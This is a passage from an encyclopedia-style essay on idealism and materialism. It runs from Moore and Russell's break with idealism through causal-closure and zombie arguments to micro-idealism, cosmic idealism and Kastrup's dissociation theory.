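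Moore could reply that being external is part of what "hand" means, which is how the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument. But then Berkeley would deny that Moore had held up a hand in that sense, and the gesture would not settle the matter. If being external is not part of the meaning, Berkeley can accept the premises, but the conclusion no longer follows. Smithson's story of the Oracle suggests that it is not part of the meaning, since people who learned that a demon causes all their experiences would probably go on talking about their hands.

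Common sense is therefore a much stronger objection to Bradley, who had to say that its truisms are not completely true, than to Berkeley, who accepted nearly all of them but gave an unusual account of what makes them true.

### Starting again from experience

Moore and Russell began by claiming that we are directly aware of things outside our minds, but illusions led both to say that we are directly aware of sense-data instead, such as the elliptical shape that a round coin presents from the side. In 1912 Russell inferred the existence of physical objects from sense-data.

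In *Our Knowledge of the External World* (1914), he tried to do without the inference. He proposed that wherever possible philosophers should replace things they have to infer with "logical constructions" out of things they already know about. His construction of a coin goes roughly as follows:

1. Each observer has a private world of appearances, seen from one point of view. There are also points of view that nobody occupies, with appearances that nobody senses.
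2. Similar appearances from neighbouring points of view belong together. A slightly narrower ellipse, for example, goes with a slightly wider one.
3. The coin is the whole class of appearances that belong together in this way.
4. The coin's position is where the lines of points of view from which it looks steadily larger would meet.

This makes a coin sound much like one of Berkeley's collections of ideas. Guyer and Horstmann argue that Russell could hardly avoid idealism once he treated physical objects as constructions, because constructing is something a mind does. They find this already in the 1912 book. But a logical construction is a class, and classes, if they exist, don't need anyone to assemble them. Whether the view is idealist depends on what the members of the class are, and in 1914 Russell insisted that sense-data are physical. But like phenomenalism, his view leaves the orderly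 pattern of unsensed appearances unexplained.

Rudolf Carnap went further in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau* after its German title. He tried to define every scientific concept from a single person's experiences and a single relation between them. His basic items are whole experiences, each including everything the person sees, hears and feels at one moment. The relation is remembering one experience as similar to another. Since these experiences have no parts, he could not say that two of them contain the same green. Instead he grouped experiences that resemble one another and used the overlaps between groups to define qualities. From qualities he tried to define the visual field and colours, then physical objects, then other people's minds.

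The later stages were only a sketch. W. V. Quine, who admired the book, pointed out that Carnap never defined what it is for a quality to be *at* a point in space and time. Carnap gave rules for assigning colours to points to make the resulting world as regular as possible, but such rules don't translate talk of physical objects into talk of experiences. Ayer later had to admit a similar failure.

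Carnap started from experience but did not think this made him an idealist. He said he could have started from physical things instead, and that the choice depended on the system's purpose. He dismissed the dispute between idealists and realists as meaningless. Guyer and Horstmann nevertheless trace his starting point to the followers of Kant who dominated German universities in his youth, and they see the same impulse in Quine's comparison of our beliefs to a web that meets experience only as a whole. They are probably right about the influence. But Quine was a physicalist, so one can believe that we build our picture of the world from experience and still think the world itself is physical.

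### A founding myth?

Baldwin calls it "one of the founding myths of analytic philosophy" that Moore and Russell refuted their idealist predecessors with common sense and a new logic. He allows that the story has some truth in it, since Russell's work on infinity helped dispose of Kant's argument that space and time lead to contradictions. But Moore and Russell never seriously discussed Hegel, and they usually misunderstood Bradley or dismissed him without much argument. Baldwin even thinks that Moore's 1903 "Refutation" gave idealists no reason to worry. That seems too harsh, because the essay did expose one bad reason for being an idealist.

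Other historians doubt that the quarrel with Bradley was as important as traditionally thought. Preti (2008) uses archival evidence to argue that nineteenth-century empirical psychology considerably influenced Moore's 1899 paper. Passmore, leading up to his chapter *Moore and Russell*, emphasises that G. F. Stout, a psychologist and philosopher who taught them both, was already defending the objectivity of what we think about. Stout shared this interest with the Austrian philosophers Franz Brentano and Alexius Meinong. Bernard Bolzano had described something very similar to mind-independent propositions as early as 1837.

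Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician who was not reacting against British idealism, is the strongest rival candidate for founder of analytic philosophy. He published a logic with quantifiers and relations in 1879, and in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he insisted on separating what is true from what anyone thinks. Michael Dummett dated analytic philosophy from a passage in that book where Frege asks how we can know about numbers, since we can't perceive them, and answers by asking what sentences about numbers mean. On Dummett's account, the movement began with this approach to thought through language, fourteen years before Moore and Russell rebelled against idealism.

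Both stories are partly right. Frege developed much of the logic first, but few people read him until Russell drew attention to his work, and Moore and Russell made idealism unfashionable in Britain. If Baldwin is right, though, idealism declined as much because philosophers' interests and methods changed as because of good arguments against it.

### Why materialism came later

Idealism no longer dominated British philosophy by the 1920s, but materialism became a leading view there only in the 1950s and 1960s. In between, many philosophers accepted neither idealism nor materialism. In 1921 Russell defended neutral monism, the view that mind and matter are both arrangements of a more basic stuff that is neither mental nor physical. C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that consciousness emerges from the brain according to laws that nobody could derive from physics. Carnap and his allies thought the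 question of which was true, idealism or materialism, had no meaning. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), said that both were answers to an improper question.

One obstacle to materialism was the sense-datum, which Moore and Russell had introduced while defending realism. Suppose a woman in a park hallucinates a green leaf. If she is aware of something that really is green, it isn't in the park, because there is no leaf there, and a surgeon wouldn't find it in her brain. Philosophers who believed in sense-data therefore had trouble finding a place for them in the physical world.

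U. T. Place, a British psychologist and philosopher working in Adelaide, removed this obstacle in "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?" (1956). He named the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that when people describe how things look to them, they are describing objects on some internal screen. When someone reports an experience of green, she is saying that it is like the experiences she normally has when she looks at something green. The experience need not be green, so it could be a process in her brain.

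Place also answered the objection that people talked about their sensations long before they knew anything about brains. He agreed that "sensation" doesn't *mean* "brain process", but pointed out that "lightning" doesn't mean "electrical discharge" either, and scientists discovered that lightning is one. Herbert Feigl, who had belonged to Carnap's circle in Vienna, defended a similar identity in a long 1958 essay. J. J. C. Smart, a former follower of Ryle whom Place won over in Adelaide, argued for the theory in 1959, relying partly on Ockham's razor. These early papers were mainly about sensations. D. M. Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) extended the theory to beliefs, desires and the rest of mental life.

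David Papineau argues in "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001) that philosophers became materialists when it became hard to resist the evidence for causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. In 1900 a physiologist could still reasonably believe that special vital or mental forces act in living bodies. By the early 1950s biochemists had explained much of what happens in cells, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had explained nerve impulses by the movement of ions. Nobody had found a gap in these physical processes where a separate mind might act on the nerves. If Papineau is right, the case for materialism came mostly from laboratory research, and Moore and Russell could not have made it in 1900.

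### What philosophers believe now

The two PhilPapers surveys show that still many more philosophers reject idealism than accept materialism. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report the 2009 survey. They invited the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, 62 of them in the United States, and 931 replied. They had chosen departments strong in analytic philosophy, so the results are weak evidence about other traditions. One question was "External world: idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism?" and another was "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?". The 2020 survey included the same questions and covered a wider range of departments. The table combines those who accepted each view with those who leaned towards it.

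| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Idealism | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Scepticism | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Non-sceptical realism | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.1% | 32.1% |

PhilPapers warns against comparing these columns directly, because the two surveys covered different populations and counted answers differently. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, idealism's share in 2020 was 4.0%, so the apparent increase comes from surveying different people.

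Each survey had far more realists than physicalists. The gap in 2009 means that at least a quarter of respondents were realists who did not endorse physicalism. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat these figures as evidence about which views are true, since philosophers' opinions seem to converge less over time than scientists' do.

The external-world question had no separate option for realist idealists, but other answers from the 2020 survey support Chalmers's view that this made little difference, at least for micro-idealists, who would have to say that some particles are conscious. Asked which kinds of thing have conscious members, only 2% of the 1,092 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards including particles. Cosmic idealists could have left particles out, so these answers don't show how many cosmic idealists there are.

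## Can materialism account for conscious observers?

Physicalists and non-physicalists about the mind disagree mostly about consciousness. An experience is conscious if there is something it is like to have it, as there is when a woman in a park sees the green of an oak. Materialists have two main arguments that her experience is nothing over and above the physical. One is based on what causes her behaviour, and the other on evidence that experience depends on the brain.

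### The causal argument

Suppose the woman says how green the oak is. Her lips move because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and a physiologist could presumably follow the chain back to the light entering her eyes without mentioning anything non-physical. But she also seems to speak because of how the leaves look to her. David Papineau developed this into an argument for physicalism, which runs roughly as follows:

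1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is causal closure.
2. Experiences have physical effects, such as the movement of her lips.
3. These effects do not all have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So experiences are physical, or grounded in physical facts.

The word "sufficient" matters because if the physical causes only contributed to the movement, a non-physical experience could supply the rest. The conclusion mentions grounding because, as Chalmers (2013) points out in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, a billiard ball can move another ball even though its particles are already a complete cause. This is possible because the ball and its particles aren't independent causes.

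An event can have two independent sufficient causes, just as a man could die from two simultaneous gunshots to the heart. But if her nerves fully account for the movement of her lips, it is hard to see what evidence there could be for a second cause that makes no difference.

Most dualists reject one of the other premises. Interactionists, such as Descartes, deny closure and say that the mind sometimes changes what the brain does. Epiphenomenalists say that the brain causes experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. On their view, the woman would have said the same thing if she had experienced nothing, so it is a remarkable coincidence that her words fit her experience. Closure alone doesn't rule out epiphenomenalism, because it allows physical events to have non-physical effects. *Varieties of Causal Closure*, by Barbara Montero, describes a two-way principle that would rule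 it out, but anyone who accepts premise 2 can reject epiphenomenalism without that principle.

Materialists sometimes argue for closure from the conservation of energy. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* explains that conservation doesn't establish closure, because a dualist can propose, as W. D. Hart did, a "psychic energy" that converts into physical energy. The physiological research that Papineau emphasises is better evidence, but nobody has traced the whole chain of causes behind a spoken sentence, so closure is a generalisation from the parts that physiologists have traced.

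Justin Tiehen, himself a physicalist, thinks the argument is sound but that nobody should become a physicalist because of it. In *Explaining Causal Closure* and *Grounding Causal Closure*, he compares closure with the principle that every event that has a cause has a cause that isn't a unicorn. This is true, but only because there are no unicorns. If there were any, they would cause some events. Tiehen argues that physicalists should similarly say that the physical world is closed because nothing non-physical ever happens, and that we are therefore justified in believing closure only if we already have a reason to believe physicalism.

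Tiehen seems right about why physicalists should think closure is true, but less right about how we could know it. A physiologist with no opinion about consciousness can check whether nerve cells obey the same laws as other matter. Interactionists should expect exceptions somewhere, so repeated failures to find any count against their view.

In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen also argues that the argument fits poorly with the role of causation in physics. Materialists may be able to restate it without the word "cause". If earlier physical states and the laws of physics determine later physical states, or at least their probabilities, then a non-physical experience makes no difference to what her lips do.

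### What happens when the brain changes

In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a 43-year-old woman who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of the back of her brain. She could still see colours and shapes, but tea looked frozen as she poured it, and people seemed to be in one place and then suddenly in another.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce experiences. In 1963, Wilder Penfield and Phanor Perot reported on epilepsy patients who were awake during brain surgery. Of 520 patients whose temporal lobes the surgeons had stimulated, 40 heard voices or music, saw familiar scenes or had similar experiences.

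Anaesthesia can remove experience altogether. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published a test that involves sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring the complexity of the electrical response on a scale from 0 to 1. They first tried it on 150 people who could report afterwards whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated all the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones. People under propofol scored below it, while people under ketamine, who were just as unresponsive but remembered dreams when they woke, scored above it. The test therefore seems to track experience and not just behaviour.

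These findings are strong evidence against a soul that can see, hear and remember without the brain. They are much weaker evidence against property dualism, which holds that laws of nature tie each experience to a brain state, because a property dualist would expect the same results. Nor do the findings decide between property dualism, materialism and idealism. Materialists can say that identifying the experience with the brain state is simpler than adding a law to connect them, and idealists can say that a brain is how someone's mind appears to others.

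### Mary and the zombies

Scientists can explain how the brain distinguishes colours, stores memories and controls speech if they find the mechanism that performs each function. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) calls these the "easy problems" and contrasts them with the "hard problem" of why experience accompanies these processes. He argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function, and that even a complete explanation of those would leave out what it is like to see green.

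In Frank Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument, Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. She doesn't know all the facts about it, because she learns what it is like when she leaves.
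3. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

If the argument is sound, materialism is false, but Mary may still have no soul and her brain may still cause all her experiences. Jackson accepted closure at the time and concluded that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. By the late 1990s he had come to accept materialism, partly because he found it hard to believe that the experience of red had played no part in his writing about it.

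Chalmers's conceivability argument is about zombies, hypothetical creatures physically identical to us but without experiences. Let *P* be the conjunction of all truths of fundamental physics, and let *Q* be some truth about consciousness, such as that the woman in the park is experiencing green.

1. *P* ∧ ¬*Q* is conceivable.
2. If *P* ∧ ¬*Q* is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If *P* ∧ ¬*Q* is possible, materialism is false.
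4. So materialism is false.

"Conceivable" here means that we can't rule something out by reasoning alone. A mile-high unicycle is conceivable, though nobody has built one. Chalmers's argument requires only that there could have been a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. He doesn't think that zombies exist or that they could exist under our laws of nature. But if such a world is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience, so they don't ground it. As Saul Kripke put it, God would have had more work to do to create consciousness after creating everything physical.

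Philosophers disagree about which premise to reject, if any. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 16% said that zombies are inconceivable, 37% that they are conceivable but impossible, and 24% that they are possible.

### How materialists reply

Materialists who find zombies inconceivable think that once we have explained everything the brain does, there is nothing left to explain. Some of them, including Keith Frankish, are illusionists. They hold that experiences don't have the private qualities that Mary supposedly discovers, but our brains represent them as having those qualities. Illusionists have to explain how the brain produces this illusion and why it is so hard to dispel. They also have to explain how a leaf can *seem* green to someone whose experience has no such qualities.

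Illusionists can use zombies to support their view. As the physicist Sean Carroll discusses in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), several philosophers have used zombies to argue *for* physicalism. Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same books as Chalmers and insist that its experiences are more than physical, but it would be wrong, since its world contains only physical things. Chalmers can reply that his twin lacks his evidence, because it has no experiences. But the same physical processes cause both of them to write what they write, and would evidently do so whether or not anyone was conscious. This is a good reason to be suspicious of our *reports* about consciousness. It is a less convincing reason to doubt pain itself, since someone with toothache seems to know about more than a tendency to report it.

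Most materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare "pain is a certain brain process" with "water is H₂O". Scientists had to discover that water is H₂O, like the nature of lightning in Place's example, because nobody could have ruled out the alternatives by reasoning alone. Philosophers call this an a posteriori identity, meaning that we can know it only through experience. But if water is H₂O, there couldn't have been water without H₂O.

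Kripke argued that the comparison with water and H₂O fails. When we seem to imagine water without H₂O, we are really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. But we can't explain away imagining pain without the brain process in the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Materialists therefore need another explanation of why the identity between pain and the brain process seems as if it could have been false. Chalmers objects that without one, they are proposing a brute necessity unlike any we find elsewhere.

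Materialists also need to find the right brain process. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested predictions from two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people. One theory predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain for as long as a person sees an image, and the other predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappears. The researchers didn't find the synchronised activity and mostly didn't find the burst. This is a problem for the two theories rather than for materialism itself, but it means that materialists who think consciousness is a brain process can't yet say which one.

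The usual explanation of why the identity seems doubtful appeals to phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about an experience by having or recalling it. Goff, in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, calls this the most popular physicalist response. Mary lacks the phenomenal concept of red until she sees red. She can then think in a new way about a brain process she had already studied, so she gains new knowledge of an old fact. Similarly, a lost walker who knows every street on a map learns something when she finds out "I am *here*", but she doesn't discover another street.

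In "Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap" (2007), Chalmers asks whether zombies would have phenomenal concepts. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves without these concepts, physics doesn't explain them. If we can't, zombies have the concepts too but lack the knowledge Mary gains, so the concepts don't explain how she gains it. Katalin Balog replies that a phenomenal concept has the experience itself as a part, so we should expect the concept to be as hard to explain in physical terms as the experience is. Her account is consistent and explains why the identity would seem doubtful even if it were true, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the identity is true. For that, materialists have to go back to the causal argument and the evidence from the brain.

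### Idealism by elimination

Materialists and dualists therefore each have a strong argument against the other. Some philosophers, as Smithson notes, have concluded that both are wrong:

1. Consciousness isn't grounded in the physical, so materialism is false.
2. The physical world is causally closed, experiences affect it, and their effects don't systematically have two independent causes. So dualism is false.
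3. The only other option is that everything is fundamentally mental.
4. So idealism is true.

Aaron Segal and Tyron Goldschmidt defend a version of this argument in *The necessity of idealism* (2018), where they define idealism as the view that the world is mental through and through. As Adam Taylor describes in his review of the volume containing their chapter, they compare idealism with physicalism and with "impurism", their name for views on which the world is neither purely physical nor purely mental. They consider property dualism the strongest kind of impurism and conclude that both it and physicalism are untenable.

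They also argue that if idealism is true, it is necessarily true. If they are right, a single possible world containing mindless matter would refute idealism. This exposes them to an objection from Colin McGinn, who in *An Argument Against Idealism* imagines a society where everyone is an idealist and turns the argument against materialism around. Applied to zombies, his idea would be roughly that we can conceive of a planet with rocks and no minds anywhere, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, mindless rocks are possible and idealism isn't necessary. Someone who accepts the zombie argument can't easily reject this one, so it looks as if either materialism and idealism are both false or neither argument works.

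Idealists could reply that when we imagine a mindless planet, we imagine only the shapes and movements of the rocks, without specifying their inner nature. We might then be imagining something mental without realising it. This is a reasonable reply for a realist idealist, but materialists can similarly reply that when we imagine a zombie, we may be leaving out something about matter that would guarantee consciousness.

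### Does idealism escape the causal problem?

Idealists can accept causal closure. They hold that physical events consist in mental ones, so physical and mental causes needn't compete. The causal argument may not even count against idealism. According to *Divine Idealism as Physicalism?*, Montero and Papineau allow a range of theories to count as physicalism, and think what matters is whether one set of causes is complete. Ideas in the mind of God could be such a set.

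However, the woman's own experience leads her to say that the oak is green, so the causes must include that experience, not just *somebody's* mental states. Whether they do depends on the kind of idealism.

Micro-idealists hold that the experiences of particles cause the effects that physics describes, and that a person's experience consists of these particle experiences. Her experience can then move her lips in the same way that one billiard ball moves another. Cosmic idealists can say something similar if her mind is an aspect of the cosmic mind. Both views can explain how experience causes behavior, but only if particle minds or a cosmic mind can make up a mind like hers. Explaining how they could is the constitution problem, which is at least as hard as the materialist's problem of explaining how experiences arise from brains.

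Berkeley and Foster avoid the constitution problem by treating human minds as fundamental alongside God's. Chalmers argues that views of this kind bring the dualist's problem back. Suppose the physical world consists in God's mental states. If the woman's mind changes those states, there will be gaps in the physical order, as on Descartes's view. If it doesn't, her experience has no effect on her lips. The problem with closure remains even if it is easier to understand how one mind affects another than how a mind affects matter.

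Phenomenalists have a less obvious version of the problem. On their view, her nerves and lips consist in what people would experience if they examined them. If closure is true, the facts about what a surgeon would observe in her nerves determine what a friend would see her lips do. The surgeon wouldn't observe her experience of green. That experience perhaps helps make up the leaves, but not the nerves that move her lips, so again it seems to make no difference to what she says.

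### Other views that survive

The elimination argument also assumes that materialism, dualism and idealism are the only options. Chalmers uses nearly the same premises to argue for a broader family of views, which he calls Russellian monism. These views start from Russell's idea that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves.

Chalmers distinguishes structural zombies, which share our physical structure, from categorical zombies, which also share the inner natures underlying that structure. When we imagine a zombie, we copy only the structure, since we don't know what the inner natures are. The conceivability argument therefore shows at most that structure isn't enough for consciousness. The causal argument shows at most that experiences are grounded in whatever causes physical events, which may include the inner natures. Both conclusions could be true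 if the inner natures of physical things help make up our experiences.

This leaves room for several views besides idealism. A panpsychist might think that mass and charge are forms of experience but that space and time aren't mental. Panprotopsychists think the inner natures are not experiences but special properties that add up to experience when arranged in the right way. Some neutral monists hold similar views. The causal argument doesn't rule out any of these, because they put the ingredients of experience among the physical causes. An idealist who wants to exclude them needs a further reason, such as that it is simpler to have only one kind of fundamental property.

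Jacek Jarocki made this difficulty clear in 2023 by using the problems of materialism and dualism to argue for panpsychism instead. But all the Russellian views face an objection from philosophers who think that physical things have no inner natures and consist only of structure or dispositions. If these philosophers are right, neither panpsychists nor realist idealists can answer the two arguments this way.

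Chalmers thinks every position on the mind-body problem is implausible, but that each becomes more probable because one of them must be true. This is a fair way to think about elimination, but ruling out some positions also makes idealism's remaining rivals more probable. Suppose someone starts 60% confident in materialism, 20% in dualism, 15% in non-idealist forms of Russellian monism and 5% in idealism. If she became certain that materialism and dualism are false, and learned nothing else that favoured one remaining option over the other, her confidence should rise to 25% in idealism and 75% in non-idealist Russellian monism.

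## Can idealism account for both the physical world and our minds?

Even if arguing by elimination rules out materialism and dualism, idealists still have to compete with the other Russellian views, which allow that something besides experience may be fundamental. To do better, idealists have to account for both a physical world that behaves as physics describes and limited, private minds like ours, using experience alone. Realist idealists have a fairly good account of the physical world, but they have much more trouble explaining our minds.

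### The gap in physics

Russell developed his point about inner natures in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he argued that physics reveals little beyond structure. For example, physicists explain electric charge by saying that an electron repels other electrons, attracts protons and accelerates in an electric field. If we ask what a proton or a field is, they tell us more about what it does to charged things, and we still don't learn what charge is like in itself.

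The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that we know very little about things if we know only their structure. Suppose we know only that some things stand in some relation with a certain pattern. We can define a relation with that pattern on any collection with enough members, so we know hardly more than how many things there are. Russell conceded the point. Physicists presumably mean something stronger, that real properties have real effects, but then it is fair to ask what those properties are.

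Realist idealists hold that the things physics describes are experiences, and they leave its equations unchanged. The physicist Arthur Eddington suggested something like this in 1928. Feser (2022), in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, traces today's panpsychism back to Eddington and Russell, though Russell was not a panpsychist.

The usual reason for choosing experience is that it is the only thing whose inner nature we know. Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism Without God*, says that every candidate she can make sense of is experiential. She counts this in idealism's favour because it makes reality intelligible, but she doesn't claim that experience is the only possibility. She is right not to, because knowing only one kind of inner nature gives us little reason to think that everything shares it.

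### Minds the size of electrons

Micro-idealists can accept causal closure and still hold that experiences have physical effects, an advantage they share with many other panpsychists. Chalmers thinks they also benefit from making *all* the fundamental properties mental, because they don't have to explain how mental properties interact with non-mental ones or say what the non-mental ones are like.

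Micro-idealists need a mental account of everything in physics, including distance. Suppose that two electrons are a metre apart and each has its own tiny experience. The distance between them doesn't seem to be part of either experience, so a micro-idealist has to treat it as an experiential relation between the two minds. The most familiar experiential relation is co-consciousness, which holds between the sight of an oak and the sound of its leaves when one person has both together. But co-consciousness connects experiences only within one mind. Empathy and joint attention do connect people, but they seem to consist in what each person separately thinks and feels.

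Micro-idealists could instead give each electron an experience that encodes its coordinates, though modern physics has no obvious place for built-in coordinates. They could treat space itself as a mind to which the electrons are related, but that is already partly cosmic idealism. They could also bet that space isn't fundamental, as many physicists working on quantum gravity suspect, but Chalmers notes that most of their theories replace ordinary space with some other space-like structure, which would need a mental account too. Finally, they could accept that space is fundamental and not mental. Robert Adams calls the resulting view "mere panpsychism", and he seems right not to call it idealism.

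Charge also *disposes* an electron to repel other electrons, and it isn't obvious why an experience should do that. Hedda Hassel Mørch proposes that experiences have certain powers by their very nature. Pain, for example, makes whoever has it try to avoid its source. If all experiences have such powers, the laws of nature might follow from what the basic experiences are like. This is quite persuasive for pain, but nobody has described an experience from which you could work out that a force falls off with the square of the distance. Micro-idealists can also follow David Hume and deny that there are any powers beyond regular patterns, or accept some basic dispositions to have experiences, as phenomenalists do.

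Physics may not even assign its basic properties to small things. In quantum mechanics, particles can be entangled, which means that the state of the whole isn't fixed by the states of its parts. Writing ↑ and ↓ for the two results of measuring an electron's spin along a vertical axis, consider two possible states of a pair:

(↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2 and (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2.

In both states, each electron on its own has an even chance of giving either result along any axis. But if you measure both electrons along the same horizontal axis, the first pair always gives opposite results and the second pair always gives matching ones. The difference belongs to the pair, so describing each electron's mind separately would leave it out. Goff, in *A conscious universe*, replies that there are empirically adequate interpretations of physics based on particles. This doesn't help micro-idealists much, because the best-known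 one, David Bohm's, also needs a wave function that guides all the particles together.

Another difficulty is the combination problem. It is hard to see why trillions of tiny experiences should add up to one experience of an oak. In 1890 William James imagined crowding twelve men together and giving each one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody thinks the whole sentence. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, Goff used an argument much like the one about zombies, that we can conceive of all the small minds having their experiences while nobody has an experience like ours.

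The same problem arises for the qualities and structure of experience. Physics has only a few kinds of basic property, so a micro-idealist must presumably make scarlet, the smell of coffee and toothache from only a few basic qualities. And the layout of the woman's visual field is nothing like the arrangement of particles in her brain.

Other panpsychists can appeal to unknown non-mental properties, but micro-idealists have only mental ones. Micro-idealists could say that human minds are also fundamental and arise from the small ones by extra laws, but that would bring back the dualist's problem with causation. Chalmers regards the combination problem as probably the most serious of these difficulties and considers micro-idealism's prospects "somewhat questionable".

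### One mind the size of the universe

Cosmic idealists start with a single mind whose experiences have the structure that physicists find in the universe and change as the laws of physics require. Chalmers leaves open whether these experiences are like seeing, thinking or imagining, and suspects that they are unlike any of ours.

This makes distance easier to explain, because experiences within one mind already stand in spatial relations, as the trunk is below the leaves in the woman's visual field. The distance between two electrons could be a relation of this kind in the cosmic mind, though idealists would still have to explain how such an experience could fit relativity. Entanglement is no longer a problem, since the wave function can be a feature of the whole experience. Powers are still puzzling, but it seems more natural for one experience to lead to another within a mind than for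 it to affect a different mind.

However, none of this explains how the woman in the park comes to have a mind of her own. Chalmers sets out an argument that it can't be explained:

1. We can conceive of the cosmic mind having all its experiences without there being any other subject.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the cosmic mind and its experiences do not ground minds like ours.
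4. So cosmic idealism is false.

Idealists who used zombies against materialism can't easily reject step 2. There are three main replies, apart from making human minds fundamental as well.

One view is that there are no other subjects, because each of us is the cosmic mind under a different guise. But if the woman and a gardener are both identical to the cosmic mind, they are identical to each other. She must also have all the cosmic mind's experiences, including the gardener's toothache. Defenders say that she has the toothache but, under her present guise, has no access to it. There is a small-scale parallel in experiments where people glimpse a grid of twelve letters. They often feel that they saw all the letters but can name only about four, and Ned Block takes cases like this to show that we experience more than we can report. Still, a toothache that she could never notice under that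 guise is much stranger than a letter someone can't name, and it is hard to say what would make the toothache hers.

Another reply is that we are parts of the cosmic mind. But parts of a subject aren't usually subjects themselves. Someone who sees and hears doesn't seem to contain a second person who only sees. Goff at one time responded to this difficulty by proposing that the cosmos also has unknown properties that aren't mental, and so gave up idealism.

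The remaining reply, familiar from Buddhist philosophy, is that there are experiences but no subjects who have them. This doesn't explain how one vast bundle of experiences could include a small, limited bundle like that of the woman, who sees only the oak and a bench. If the cosmic experience takes in everything at once, it isn't clear that anything in it feels limited in that way.

Cosmic idealists also have to say why the cosmic mind deserves to be called a mind. If its experiences only follow the equations of physics, it apparently does very little thinking, valuing or reasoning. Chalmers calls this the austerity problem. Idealists could suppose that the cosmic mind has a richer mental life, but physics gives us no reason to believe in the extra structure this would require, and that structure may do nothing. Also, if experience always has a separate object, as Moore thought, a mind with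 nothing outside it may be hallucinating.

Chalmers suggests that the cosmic mind might imagine universes to find out how they would develop, and that we might live in one of them. He also adapts Nick Bostrom's simulation argument to support a related view. If superintelligent beings run most simulations of universes in their own minds, then most creatures live inside someone's mind. But he admits that the mental states that run the simulations needn't be conscious and might have a non-mental basis, in which case idealism would be false.

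Chalmers concludes that cosmic idealism is the most promising form of idealism and about as promising as any form of panpsychism. He doesn't know whether the constitution problem has a solution, but he thinks the first reply is most worth developing.

### Kastrup's dissociated universe

Bernardo Kastrup has developed the first reply in the most detail. In *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), he appeals to dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient seems to have several distinct personalities, or "alters". He pictures a healthy mind as a network in which a chain of associations leads from any thought or feeling to any other. Dissociation cuts some of the links, so one part of the network can no longer reach the rest. According to Kastrup, each of us is a part of the cosmic mind that has been cut off in this way.

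He draws the boundaries around living things. We can choose whether to count fuel as part of a car, but a person can't decide that her chair is part of her body. Metabolism also sets living things apart as a natural group, so he thinks even amoebae are alters. Before life, the cosmic mind had thoughts but no perceptions. Once a boundary formed, thoughts outside it could affect the alter inside, which experienced their influence as a perceived world. The bench in the park is how some of the cosmic mind's thoughts appear to the woman, while the oak, being alive, is how another alter appears to her. People see the same bench because the same thoughts surround them all.

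Similarly, her brain is how her own inner life looks from outside. This lets Kastrup explain why brain activity and experience are correlated without claiming that the brain produces experience. The account is consistent with the effects of brain damage and anaesthetics, since the injury or the drug would also be the appearance of something mental. But it is hard to test. Most of what the liver does seems to involve no experience, and Kastrup replies that it may involve experiences we can't report. He also thinks the boundary becomes more porous when metabolism slows. Propofol anaesthesia lowers the brain's metabolism considerably, yet people usually report no experiences when they wake. Kastrup could say they had experiences they can't report, but he could say the same about any apparent lack of experience.

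Kastrup's most striking evidence is a German patient whom Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described in 2015. Some of her alters could see and others were blind. When a blind alter was in control, the usual electrical response to visual patterns was missing, even though her eyes were open. Kastrup takes this to show that dissociation can literally blind part of a mind. But his theory requires experiences to continue in the wider mind while an alter has no access to them, and the missing brain response suggests that the patient wasn't seeing at all. The older case of "Miss Beauchamp", one of whose alters reportedly remained conscious while another was in charge, is closer to what the theory requires, but the evidence relies heavily on what the alter said.

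*Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"* (Kastrup, 2018) quotes Peter Hankins, a writer on consciousness, who asks why a patient's alters don't each get a new body if dissociation is what gives us bodies. Kastrup has a partial answer. Brain scans can distinguish real patients from actors imitating them, so dissociation within a person does have a visible appearance, though it is a pattern of brain activity and not a body. But this doesn't explain why dissociation in the cosmic mind should look like an entire metabolising organism.

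Goff objects that Kastrup hasn't explained how dissociation divides a mind. Kastrup (2020), in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, replies that we needn't explain it to know that it happens, whereas nobody has ever seen two minds merge into one. Psychiatrists have established that one person's memory, behaviour and sense of self can fragment, but not that one subject can become several, as Kastrup's reply requires. Materialists can attribute the fragmentation to poor communication within a brain, but that explanation isn't available for the cosmic mind, which had no brain before the first organisms appeared.

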